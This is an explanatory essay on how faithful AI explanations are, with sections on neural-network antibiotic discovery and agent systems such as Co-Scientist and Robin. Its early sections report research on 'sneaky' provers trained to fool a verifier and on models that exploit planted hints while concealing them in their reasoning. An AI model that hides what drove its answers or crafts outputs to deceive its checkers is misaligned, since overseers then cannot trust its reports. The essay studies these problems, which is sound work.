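In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right. They could do this reliably for solutions from before the training, but became slower and less accurate with later ones, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where a check is most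 useful.

To restore readability, the researchers set up a game between a large "prover" and a much smaller "verifier", which learns to estimate whether a solution is correct. The prover is randomly assigned a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, but the solutions must actually be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on data that includes solutions from the earlier provers, so that it learns to detect the tricks that worked before.

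The version that worked best first subtracts the average verifier score for the current batch of solutions to a problem. Write V′ for a solution's score after this subtraction. The reward is then

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role (correct when helpful, incorrect when sneaky);
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not fit the role;
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative.

A correct solution therefore receives a penalty if the verifier rates it less convincing than average, so the helpful prover has to produce solutions that are both correct and easy to check.

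Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as readable as the original model's, and substantially more of them were correct. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The game worked when the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed these problems.

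The sneaky solutions also became subtler and harder for people to detect, although this part of the human study had design flaws. More encouragingly, solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, even though no human judged them during training.

The prover-verifier game makes a model's solutions easier to read and check, but as its designers point out, this does not make them faithful. A reader can verify an answer from a readable solution even if the model used a different computation to produce it. This is often enough in mathematics, because the reader can inspect each line of the solution. The training also needs problems with known answers, so a developer could apply it to proposed drugs only where trials had already settled which proposals were correct.

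The loss of readability later appeared in a much larger system. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model (2025) by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning, and the model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, as Young notes. Chen and colleagues tested the effect on faithfulness directly in their hint study. By Young's account, they found that training on correct outcomes made models somewhat more likely to mention hints, but the improvement then levelled off. In a further experiment, models earned reward for exploiting hints, and disclosing the hints did not affect the reward. The models came to use the hints more, but they mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

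### Rewarding honest reports

The obvious remedy is to reward the disclosure too. Young describes work by Wang and colleagues that made consistent reasoning an explicit aim of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. This narrowed the gap between the reasons models stated and what drove their answers. The result is evidence that developers can improve faithfulness by training for it, but consistency is an imperfect target because an explanation can fit an answer without describing how the model reached it, as the description of carrying the 1 did with the answer 95.

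Planted hints offer a more direct training target, because they partly supply the record of real reasons that ordinary training lacks. Researchers know about one influence because they planted it, and they have at least some evidence that it changed the answer. They could reward a model for reporting the hint when it affected the answer and penalise it for reporting a hint that had no effect. Without the penalty, a model could earn the reward by mentioning every hint it saw.

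Even so, a model could pass such training by acting as a human simulator, reporting whatever influences a person reading the question would suspect. People notice most planted hints, so the model's reports would be wrong mainly about influences that no reader would notice.

One of the existing hints comes close to testing this. The experimenters reorder the options so that the target always comes first, instead of adding a sentence. Young found that in 38% of the cases where models followed this pattern, neither the reasoning nor the answer contained any word connected with it, compared with 2.4% for the hint that gave a professor's opinion. There were only 186 cases of the reordering hint, and a search for words such as "pattern" and "sequence" may miss some acknowledgments. But the features that lead a model to favour one molecule over another are more like the order of the options than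 a sentence about a professor, and a model trained only on visible hints would have had no training in reporting such features.

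## Antibiotics found by neural networks

Chemists can test a molecule without knowing why a model selected it. The first neural networks to find antibiotics produced no explanations for their selections, and laboratory scientists had to work out afterwards how the drugs killed bacteria. More recently, researchers have used neural networks to help with that work too. Much of this research comes from James Collins's laboratory at MIT and from Jonathan Stokes, who worked there before starting his own group at McMaster University in Canada.

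### How a molecule becomes a score

The best-known of these drugs is halicin, reported in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020). To train the network that found it, the researchers added 2,335 different molecules, one at a time, to cultures of the bacterium *E. coli* and measured growth after 16 hours. Most came from a library of approved drugs and the rest were natural products. The researchers labelled a molecule a hit if it cut growth by at least 80%, and 120 molecules, about 5% of the total, were hits.

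The network treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. Each atom starts with a list of numbers for properties such as its element, its charge and how many hydrogens it carries. Each bond has a list too, which records for example whether the bond is single or double and whether it is part of a ring. The network then updates every bond's list using the lists of its neighbours. If h_b is the list for bond b, one update is

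new h_b = f(W × (h_b ⊕ Σ h_c)),

where the sum runs over the neighbouring bonds c, ⊕ joins two lists end to end, W is a table of numbers that training adjusts, and f is a fixed non-linear function. After one update, a bond's list reflects its immediate neighbours. After five, the number used for halicin, it reflects a larger piece of the molecule.

The network adds up the lists across the molecule and appends 200 standard chemical measurements, because local updates can miss properties of a large molecule as a whole. A final stage turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which training pushes towards 1 for hits and towards 0 for everything else. The researchers trained 20 copies of the network, each from different starting numbers and on a different selection of the data, and averaged their scores.

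This procedure includes no information about how a molecule stops bacteria from growing. Penicillin prevents them from building cell walls and tetracycline prevents them from making proteins, but both receive the same label if they stop growth in the test. The network can score well by recognising the chemistry behind either effect, or features that merely tend to accompany antibacterial activity in the training molecules. The 20 copies may also rely on different features, in which case their average does not reflect a single line of reasoning.

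The scores were still useful. Stokes and colleagues used them to rank the 6,111 molecules of the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of compounds already under study for human diseases, and tested the top 99 that were not in the training data. Fifty-one of them stopped *E. coli* from growing, compared with two of the 63 lowest-ranked molecules.

Halicin, which other researchers had studied as a possible diabetes treatment, ranked 89th. Stokes and colleagues picked it from the 51 active molecules because it was still at an early stage of development, was structurally unlike the training molecules and had low predicted toxicity. The toxicity prediction came from a second network, trained on 1,478 molecules, 94 of which had proved toxic in clinical trials. They also ranked the library with five other models. Halicin came 61st in one ranking but between 273rd and 1,987th in the other four, so a team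 that tested the top 99 from any of those four would have missed it.

The researchers later retrained the network on the new results and used it to score 107 million molecules from an online database in four days. They chose 23 high-scoring molecules that did not resemble known antibiotics. Eight of these stopped at least one of five species of bacteria from growing.

### What halicin does to a bacterium

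Researchers commonly look for an antibiotic's target by growing bacteria with the drug until some become resistant, then sequencing their DNA. If the resistant bacteria share mutations in the gene for one protein, the drug probably acts on that protein. This method failed for halicin because no resistant *E. coli* appeared after 30 days in liquid culture or seven days on plates.

The researchers next measured which genes the bacteria switched on and off when exposed to halicin. The results suggested a problem with the proton gradient. Bacteria keep more protons outside their inner membrane than inside it, and the protons' tendency to flow back powers much of the cell's work. That tendency comes from differences in acidity (ΔpH) and voltage across the membrane. Several tests suggested that halicin removes the difference in acidity.

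| Test | Result with halicin | Connection with the proton gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring gene activity | Genes for movement became less active | Earlier studies had found that bacteria move less when the force across the membrane collapses |
| Making the growth medium less acidic | Halicin became weaker | The cell depends less on ΔpH when its surroundings are less acidic |
| Adding a fluorescent dye that gathers in the membrane when the voltage is high | Fluorescence fell | A cell that loses ΔpH raises its voltage and takes up more dye, which dims when concentrated |
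| Adding tetracycline | Halicin made tetracycline less effective | Tetracycline needs ΔpH to enter the cell |
| Adding kanamycin | The two drugs strengthened each other | Kanamycin enters mainly because of the voltage |

The dye test also distinguishes halicin from drugs that tear the membrane open, such as polymyxin B, which made the fluorescence rise. It is less clear how halicin removes the gradient. Extra iron made halicin more potent, so Stokes and colleagues suggest that the drug may bind iron before reaching the membrane.

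These experiments explain what halicin does, but not why the network gave it a high score. Halicin's closest relative in the training data was nithiamide, an antiparasitic drug that also contains a nitro group (one nitrogen atom and two oxygens), and the network may have relied on that resemblance. Nitro drugs often work only after a cell's enzymes convert them into something toxic, but *E. coli* that lacked the two enzymes that activate nitrofurantoin, a nitro antibiotic, remained just as sensitive to halicin. The network could therefore have been right about halicin because of a resemblance that has little to do with how the drug kills bacteria. This is speculation, but the laboratory work does not rule it out.

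Halicin also worked in mice. It reduced bacteria below the detectable level in five of six mice whose wounds were infected with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that the usual antibiotics could not treat. In a second experiment, it cleared *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe gut infections, from all four treated mice within 96 hours. These groups were small, but researchers could judge the results without understanding the network.

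### The part of the molecule behind the score

Collins's laboratory next tried to get some explanation from the network itself. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Wong and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus* and measured their toxicity to human cells. They trained networks similar to the one that had found halicin on the results, and used these networks to score about 12 million further compounds. For the promising ones, they looked for a "rationale", a small part of the molecule that was enough to produce the high score.

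The search program removes an outer bond or ring from the molecule and has the network score what remains. There are too many possible sequences of cuts to try them all, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, which mostly explores the sequences that have worked best so far. Suppose a molecule of 30 atoms scores 0.90. Removing one side chain lowers the score to 0.88, and also removing a ring lowers it to 0.85. Any further cut to the remaining 12 atoms brings the score below 0.2, so those 12 atoms are the rationale.

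Molecules that share a rationale form a candidate class, which chemists can investigate together. Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds and found that active ones were more common in these classes. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

A rationale is more likely to be faithful than the explanations that language models write about themselves, because it comes from the scores of the network that made the prediction. But it only identifies the atoms the score depends on. Those atoms might bind to a bacterial protein, help the molecule get into the cell, or just mark a chemical family that happened to include many active members in the training data. The network's scores for the trimmed fragments may also be less reliable, because the fragments may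 not resemble the complete molecules in the training data.

Chemists can test a rationale by making related molecules with and without the 12 atoms. If only the molecules that contain them kill bacteria, the atoms matter to the antibacterial effect as well as to the model's score. Neither the rationale nor this test would show what the atoms do inside a bacterium, so Wong and colleagues had to run separate experiments on the new class. These suggested that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane, much as halicin does.

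### A predicted target for enterololin

*Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) reviews two later drugs from Stokes's group. The first, abaucin (2023), came from a network trained on *A. baumannii*. This time researchers found resistant mutants, whose mutations lay next to the gene for LolF, a protein that helps carry lipoproteins from the inner membrane to the outer one. Lipoproteins are proteins with a fatty anchor, and bacteria such as *A. baumannii* and *E. coli* cannot build their outer membrane without them. Measurements of gene activity also indicated that abaucin disrupts lipoprotein transport.

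The group used AI for a different purpose with the second drug, enterololin (2025). They found the compound in an ordinary laboratory screen of 10,747 molecules against a strain of *E. coli* associated with Crohn's disease. The researchers removed candidates that were the wrong size or too similar to known drugs. They then used a neural network called DiffDock to predict where enterololin binds.

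DiffDock uses the structures of a protein and a small molecule to predict how the two fit together. Its developers randomly moved and twisted the small molecules in known pairs and trained the network to reverse these changes. In use, the network starts with the molecule in random positions and adjusts each one step by step until it is plausible. A second network estimates how likely each final position is to be right. For enterololin, the most probable position was in LolE, the part of LolCDE that receives the lipoproteins. LolCDE is the *E. coli* counterpart of the system that abaucin disrupts.

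On its own this was weak evidence, since docking programs will produce a best position even for molecules that do not bind. The group therefore tested the prediction in three ways:

- They grew bacteria that could resist enterololin and found the mutations in the genes for LolC or LolE. The mutations could have appeared anywhere in the bacterium's DNA, so this result did not depend on DiffDock being right.
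- They sequenced the bacteria's RNA to find out which genes responded to the drug, and the pattern fitted a failure of lipoprotein transport.
- They used CRISPR, a tool for altering or silencing chosen genes, to reduce production of the suspected target. The results again pointed to lipoprotein transport.

According to Stokes, the study of enterololin's mechanism took about six months and cost about $60,000, whereas such studies can take up to two years and cost around $2 million. His estimate compares one success with a general figure. The group had also already studied the same transport system for abaucin. Gartrell and colleagues describe the docking as a test of the hypothesis that enterololin acts on this system. If the researchers already suspected it, DiffDock's task was much easier than picking one target from the thousands of proteins in a bacterium. Resistant mutants might also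 have led the group to LolCDE without any prediction, as they had led to LolF. The model probably helped mainly by showing the group early which experiments were worth doing.

DiffDock is as opaque as the network that found halicin, and nobody can say in detail why it predicted that enterololin binds to LolE. But unlike that network, which predicted only that a molecule would work, DiffDock predicted part of how enterololin works. Experiments could then confirm that explanation without anyone having to explain the model.

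Knowing the target has practical uses. Enterololin is weak against ordinary *E. coli*, but it was 1,024 times more potent against a strain altered so that drugs enter easily and stay inside. This suggested that the drug acts well on its target but does not reach it easily, so the group combined it with SPR741, a compound that loosens the outer membrane. The combination was as potent against the Crohn's-related strain as enterololin alone was against the altered one. The combination also treated infected mice and appeared to leave most of their other gut bacteria unaffected.

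Knowing the target also helps researchers predict which other bacteria the drug will affect. The group presents enterololin as specific to one family, the Enterobacteriaceae. Gartrell and colleagues, some of whom are developing a different drug against the same transport system, note that it has moderate activity against *Serratia marcescens*, which belongs to another family but has its own LolCDE. They suggest that the drug's range depends on how similar the target is across species. They also say that too little is known about the system in *S. marcescens* and *A. baumannii* to explain why enterololin's potency differs between them.

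### Molecules designed from scratch

Halicin, abaucin and enterololin were existing compounds, but other networks design new ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* (Sanapalli, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes SyntheMol, which combines a network that scores molecules with the kind of tree search that Wong and colleagues used to trim molecules down. SyntheMol uses the search to build molecules up, looking for ones that score well on several properties at once.

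In 2025, Collins's laboratory used generative networks to design antibiotics against gonorrhoea and *S. aureus*. For gonorrhoea, the researchers started from a chemical fragment with high predicted activity and had the programs build complete molecules around it. For *S. aureus*, they let the programs generate molecules more freely. Other networks scored the millions of resulting designs. Many designs were impractical to make. The researchers synthesised 24 compounds, and seven acted selectively against bacteria. The two best, NG1 and DN1, killed drug-resistant strains and reduced infections in mice. NG1 worked against gonorrhoea and DN1 against MRSA.

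Experiments suggest that NG1 interacts with LptA, a protein that helps build the outer membrane and that no existing antibiotic targets. DN1 appears to disrupt the bacterial membrane broadly rather than act on one particular protein. In both cases, the evidence came from experiments on bacteria after the molecules had been designed. The score that guided the design rewarded predicted activity, so a molecule could do well by any mechanism.

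Designing molecules to score well is more likely to exploit a network's errors than ranking a library is. A library contains only the molecules that people happened to include, whereas a generator can search an enormous space for high scores, including those of molecules that score well only because the network is wrong about them. Seven of the 24 designed molecules succeeded, compared with 51 of 99 from the library where halicin was found, as one would expect if the generator were exploiting such errors. But the projects involved different bacteria, and the researchers designing molecules deliberately looked for unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar molecules from the online database are a fairer comparison, and eight of those 23 succeeded, which is only a slightly higher rate than for the designed molecules.

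### Does it matter that nobody can explain the suggestion?

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that the opacity of neural networks often does not undermine discoveries like these. He is responding to other philosophers who worry that scientists cannot justify conclusions they reach with opaque models. He accepts that neural networks are opaque. Anyone can inspect the numbers inside one, but in general nobody can translate them into an understandable account of how the network gets from input to output.

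Duede's argument uses an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the "context of discovery", in which scientists come up with an idea, and the "context of justification", in which they establish whether it is true. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and the dream has no bearing on whether later experiments support it. He argues that scientists can use a network's output in the same way, to decide which ideas to pursue. The network's past accuracy is a good enough reason to follow its suggestions, but it is not enough to establish the final claim, which scientists have to justify by other means.

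In one of Duede's examples, researchers trained a network to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory, so they knew the theory could be improved. They compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, all related to stress in the rock, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None was among the network's inputs or outputs, and nobody knows whether the network represents them. Duede thinks this doesn't matter, because the revised theory is supported by physics and by its own success at prediction.

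Duede does not discuss antibiotics, but halicin fits his argument well. The score was a reason to test 99 molecules. The evidence that halicin kills bacteria came from cultures and mice, and it would be just as strong if the researchers had chosen halicin at random. His argument also suggests a limited role for rationales like those of Wong and colleagues. In another of his examples, mathematicians measured which inputs most affected a network's accuracy. Duede considers the objection that this counts as interpreting the network. He replies that the mathematicians could have found the same inputs by trying different combinations, and that the final proof did not depend on the measurement. Similarly, a rationale may save chemists time, but experiments have to establish whether the substructure matters.

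Duede acknowledges that opacity becomes a problem when people treat a network's output as a finding, or base a high-stakes decision such as a medical diagnosis directly on it. In drug research, the same output can be unproblematic in one use and a problem in another. Stokes and colleagues used predicted toxicity to help choose which active molecule to study first, so a mistake would have wasted some laboratory time. If a company skipped a toxicity test because the network predicted that a molecule was safe, the prediction would become the evidence for safety, and it would matter a great deal whether the network had relied on the relevant chemistry.

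His argument does not cover the antibiotics a network may miss. Researchers follow up the molecules a network ranks highly and ignore nearly all the others. Of the 107 million molecules scored from the online database, only 6,820 scored above 0.7, and the researchers tested 23. If an unexplained ranking systematically underrates some kind of antibiotic, they may never find out. Stokes and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing 63 low-ranked molecules from the first library, two of which were active. The risk of missing antibiotics does not weaken the evidence for halicin.

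The argument also relies entirely on the tests for justification, and a few days of experiments in mice would miss a delayed harm like the one in the invented heart case. In a case like that, the network's reasons could matter even though it only made a suggestion.

The published evidence for all these compounds still comes from laboratory cultures and animals. No human trial appears to have begun for halicin, more than six years after the paper on it, or for abaucin, enterololin, NG1, DN1 or the class that Wong and colleagues found. Stokes's company, Stoked Bio, has licensed enterololin and is trying to improve it for use in people. Phare Bio, a non-profit that works with Collins's laboratory, is also trying to improve NG1 and DN1 for use in people.

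## Drug proposals with reasons written by AI agents

The network that found halicin gave each molecule only a score. When a scientist asks a language model to propose a drug, the model usually also writes a fluent explanation of how the drug should work, often with references. Chemists can use this explanation to plan experiments, but it is not necessarily evidence for the drug. The experiments with planted hints showed that models often omit what influenced their answers.

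Suppose a model proposes a leukaemia drug because the drug's name often appears in papers on blood cancer, but gives as its reason that the drug blocks a certain enzyme. The drug might kill leukaemia cells in the laboratory, and might even do so by blocking that enzyme, but neither result would show that the enzyme influenced the model's choice. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the drug works, that it works by the stated mechanism, and that this mechanism led the model to propose it.

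### A tournament of hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents, each of which is a language model with its own instructions and tools. After a scientist types in a research goal, one agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, another criticises them as a peer reviewer would, and a third rewrites the most successful ones. All the agents in the study ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0.

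A ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time, often by simulating a debate between scientists, and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. In the standard Elo system, the probability that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. The winner of each comparison gains points and the loser drops points, and an unexpected result moves the ratings further.

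Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system worked longer. But Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are not based on an independent measure of truth. A hypothesis gains points when a language model picks the argument for it, so the tournament favours plausible mechanisms. The method resembles training on human approval, but it selects among written proposals and does not change the model.

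### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

The researchers gave oncologists 30 of Co-Scientist's top-ranked proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The oncologists chose five drugs, partly because of how the drugs might act on the disease. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in culture, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

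Binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug, halved the growth of some leukaemia cells at a concentration of only 2 nanomolar. But an earlier trial had found limited efficacy in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, and the cell experiments could not test whether that would work better.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts reviewed the results and selected three, of which only KIRA6 had a substantial effect. KIRA6 inhibits IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line, KG-1a, at 10 nM, compared with 180 nM for a non-leukaemia control line. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold difference. Halving growth in the other three leukaemia lines took 144, 870 and 1,750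 nM, so two of them were less sensitive than the control line.

All eight drugs were highly ranked, so the experiments could not show whether low-ranked drugs would have done worse. The halicin study had tested low-ranked molecules to make that comparison. Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Five had a clearly greater combined effect than expected in one leukaemia line, and three did in the other.

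These experiments measured whether cells grew, which is weak evidence about mechanism. Binimetinib blocks a growth pathway that the control cells probably do not depend on. It was much less potent against those cells, as the stated mechanism predicts. For KIRA6, a stronger test would be to remove IRE1α from KG-1a cells. If KIRA6 still killed them just as easily, it would have to be acting on something else.

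In another project, researchers asked Co-Scientist to propose the mechanism by which certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top hypothesis was that this DNA uses the tails of various bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers had already reached the same conclusion through experiments they had not yet published. Those experiments support the mechanism directly, regardless of what led Co-Scientist to propose it.

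### Robin and an eye disease

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Unlike Co-Scientist, it also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the procedure and the prompts in their paper, *Robin*.

Robin first reviewed 151 papers and wrote ten proposals, each pairing a possible cause of the disease with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the one it ranked highest concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. These cells engulf and digest material shed by the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis.

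After reviewing about 400 more papers, Robin suggested 30 existing drugs and wrote a report on each. The judge compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random. The program then used the results to estimate a strength s for each drug, under a model in which drug i beats drug j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). For example, a drug of strength 3 should win three-quarters of its comparisons with a drug of strength 1.

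FutureHouse's scientists tested the top five candidates. Y-27632, which inhibits the enzyme ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632, and proposed more drugs. The scientists tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

Both Robin's analysis and a human analysis of the experiment found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase, whereas the human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. The paper describes the two methods as similar apart from a minimal background correction, which does not obviously explain the difference.

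The evidence also becomes weaker further along the proposed chain from drug to disease:

- **ROCK and phagocytosis.** Two ROCK inhibitors had the expected effect. *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity* (2021) had already reported that blocking ROCK could restore phagocytosis in retinal cells that lacked a receptor needed for it.
- **ABCA1.** The activity of this gene, which helps cells export fats, tripled in cells treated with Y-27632. Robin's analysis connected this with the disease, but any treatment that makes cells engulf more material might have the same effect, as Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers did not measure gene activity with ripasudil.
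- **Phagocytosis and the disease.** Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had earlier searched for drugs that increase phagocytosis in these cells. They described failure of phagocytosis as only "possibly" a cause of age-related macular degeneration.

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, wrote that Robin produced every hypothesis, chose every experiment and did all the data analysis, and that people only carried out the physical experiments. The paper shows that people did more than this. Robin suggested testing whether the cells engulfed fragments of light-sensing cells, but the scientists used fluorescent beads instead because they were available. Experts also wrote the detailed instructions the data-analysis agent needed, and a person did the first stage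 of processing the genetic data.

In 2026, Rodriques and colleagues added that the work now included tests in primary human retinal cells. They also described a less familiar proposal, that an experimental drug called KL001 could increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm. Researchers could test this mechanism by disabling the cells' internal clock and checking whether KL001 still has an effect. Nature Asia (2026) noted that any treatments would still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials when *Nature* published the papers on Robin and Co-Scientist in May.

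### Stanford's virtual biotech

A team at Stanford had previously built the Virtual Lab, in which a few agents held meetings and designed 92 nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Laboratory tests found two that bound well to both the original virus and newer variants. But Kyle Swanson, one of the system's creators, said in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) that the agents were "too agreeable with each other". This weakness matters for any system that relies on agents to find one another's mistakes.

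*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's next system, in which a "Chief Scientific Officer" agent divides a question among specialist agents in areas such as genetics and clinical data, then combines their findings. In the system's largest project, more than 37,000 agents extracted results from records of 55,984 clinical trials. Other agents added information about the gene each drug targeted, including how active that gene is in different cell types.

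Drugs whose target genes are active mainly in particular cell types were 40% more likely to advance from Phase I to Phase II and 48% more likely to reach the market. If 10% of other drugs reached the market, about 15% of these drugs would. They also had 32% lower rates of adverse events. Business Today reports that the AI agents took less than a week to finish a task that the researchers said could take people years.

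A natural explanation is that a drug with a more specific target disturbs fewer healthy cells. The analysis is consistent with this, but it only looks back at past trials, so it cannot rule out other explanations. Specific targets might be better understood, or companies might choose them more often for diseases that are easier to treat. Agents could also make the same mistake in thousands of records, so a large number of trials does not by itself make the results reliable.

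In a second project, the agents assessed B7-H3, a protein associated with lung cancer. They found high levels of it in fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) near tumours, and concluded that these fibroblasts appeared to suppress the immune response. They proposed an antibody-drug conjugate, in which an antibody attaches to cells that carry B7-H3 and delivers a toxic drug to them.

According to Business Today, the agents used only information from before January 2025. In August 2025, a pharmaceutical company, which The Stanford Daily identifies as Merck, independently developed the same broad strategy, and its therapy later received breakthrough designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Stanford team called this independent validation.

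The dates make this claim doubtful. The FDA gives breakthrough designation only to drugs with preliminary evidence from patients, and developing a drug and obtaining that evidence usually takes years. In October 2023, Merck announced that it would work with Daiichi Sankyo on ifinatamab deruxtecan, an antibody-drug conjugate against B7-H3 that was already in clinical trials. It received breakthrough designation for a type of lung cancer in August 2025. If this is the therapy the team meant, the idea was public more than a year before the agents' cut-off date, and the agents could have found it in their searches. The paper's abstract mentions "differentiation opportunities", which suggests that the agents were comparing their proposal with competing drugs.

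The company's results could still show that B7-H3 is a good target. But they would not confirm the agents' account of fibroblasts, because the drug might work mainly by killing cancer cells that carry B7-H3. The results are also about the company's molecule, whereas the agents proposed only a strategy.

In the third project, the agents tried to explain why a drug called vixarelimab had failed in a trial for ulcerative colitis. They suggested that other signals in the body could compensate for the one the drug blocks. The project's website, Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, describes such analyses as hypotheses that need further testing. The team plans laboratory tests of other targets the system has identified.

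### Did the stated reasons lead to the proposals?

| Proposal | Evidence that it works | Evidence for the stated mechanism | Evidence that the mechanism led to the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIRA6 for leukaemia | Strong effect on one of four leukaemia cell lines, relative to control cells | Differences between cell lines, which have other possible explanations | Earlier research on IRE1α in leukaemia, which Co-Scientist cited |
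| Ripasudil for macular degeneration | Increased phagocytosis in cultured cells | A similar effect from another ROCK inhibitor | Good for the general aim, but weak for the detailed mechanism |
| Antibody-drug conjugate against B7-H3 | None for the agents' own proposal; some for the company's drug | Patterns in existing data | None beyond the agents' own account |

The evidence in the last column is strongest for Robin. Robin set the aim of increasing phagocytosis before it searched for drugs, so that aim clearly shaped the search. Ghareeb and colleagues traced its suggestion of Y-27632 to a single paper in its literature search, which reported that the drug increased phagocytosis in human retinal cells. Robin then proposed ripasudil after it had results showing that Y-27632, which inhibits the same enzyme, had worked.

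The detailed mechanisms are harder to trace. Robin prompts the model to write a drug's name first, then a "compelling mechanistic hypothesis" and then its reasoning, so the written hypothesis and reasoning cannot have influenced the choice of drug. The model may have considered the mechanism beforehand in its hidden reasoning, or it may have chosen the drug for another reason and then found a mechanism to fit.

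However, the judge reads the explanation when ranking the drugs, and scientists may read it when deciding which ones to test. A drug with a persuasive but mistaken explanation could therefore be tested before a better one.

Researchers could investigate this by adapting the experiments with planted hints. They could remove the paper on Y-27632 from Robin's search results and run the system many times. If Robin proposed the drug just as often and gave the same explanation, the paper was probably not the reason. They could also replace the written mechanisms for the same list of drugs, to measure how much the explanations affect the ranking. Gottweis and colleagues tested changes to individual agents in Co-Scientist, but they were measuring the quality of its hypotheses. They found, for example, that access to search tools helped the reviewing agent avoid hypotheses that seemed new but were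 implausible.

### How scientists judge the hypotheses

Experts had difficulty judging the written proposals consistently. Ghareeb and colleagues showed experts some pairs of Robin's drug hypotheses more than once. The experts preferred the same hypothesis 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The language-model judge preferred the same hypothesis 88% of the time.

The judge also agreed fairly well with the experts. On average, 7.25 of its top ten hypotheses were in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as chance would predict. But the researchers had used the experts' comparisons to write the judge's instructions, so some agreement was to be expected. The judge's greater consistency does not make it more accurate, because a judge that always chose the longer proposal would also be perfectly consistent.

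In a separate study, biomedical experts compared Co-Scientist with three general-purpose language models on 11 research problems they had written themselves. They did not know which system had produced each answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5. Its hypotheses scored 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions. It also measured experts' opinions of the hypotheses, not whether the hypotheses were true.

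### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions that can arise when researchers rely on AI tools:

- **Explanatory depth:** researchers believe they understand something in more detail than they do.
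- **Exploratory breadth:** researchers believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that suit the tools.
- **Objectivity:** researchers believe a tool has no point of view, when it reflects the data and choices of the people who made it.

A written mechanism could easily create the first illusion. Someone who reads that KIRA6 kills leukaemia cells by blocking IRE1α may feel they know why the drug works, although the experiments measured only growth. With halicin's score, by contrast, it was obvious that nobody yet had an explanation.

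Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and has little access to negative results, which scientists often do not publish. Gottweis and colleagues warn that such systems could make research less diverse and weaken critical thinking.

One reply follows from Duede's argument that experiments can justify an idea from an opaque model. The reply holds if scientists test the mechanism as well as the drug. If they test only the drug, a positive result can make the untested mechanism seem more certain than it is.

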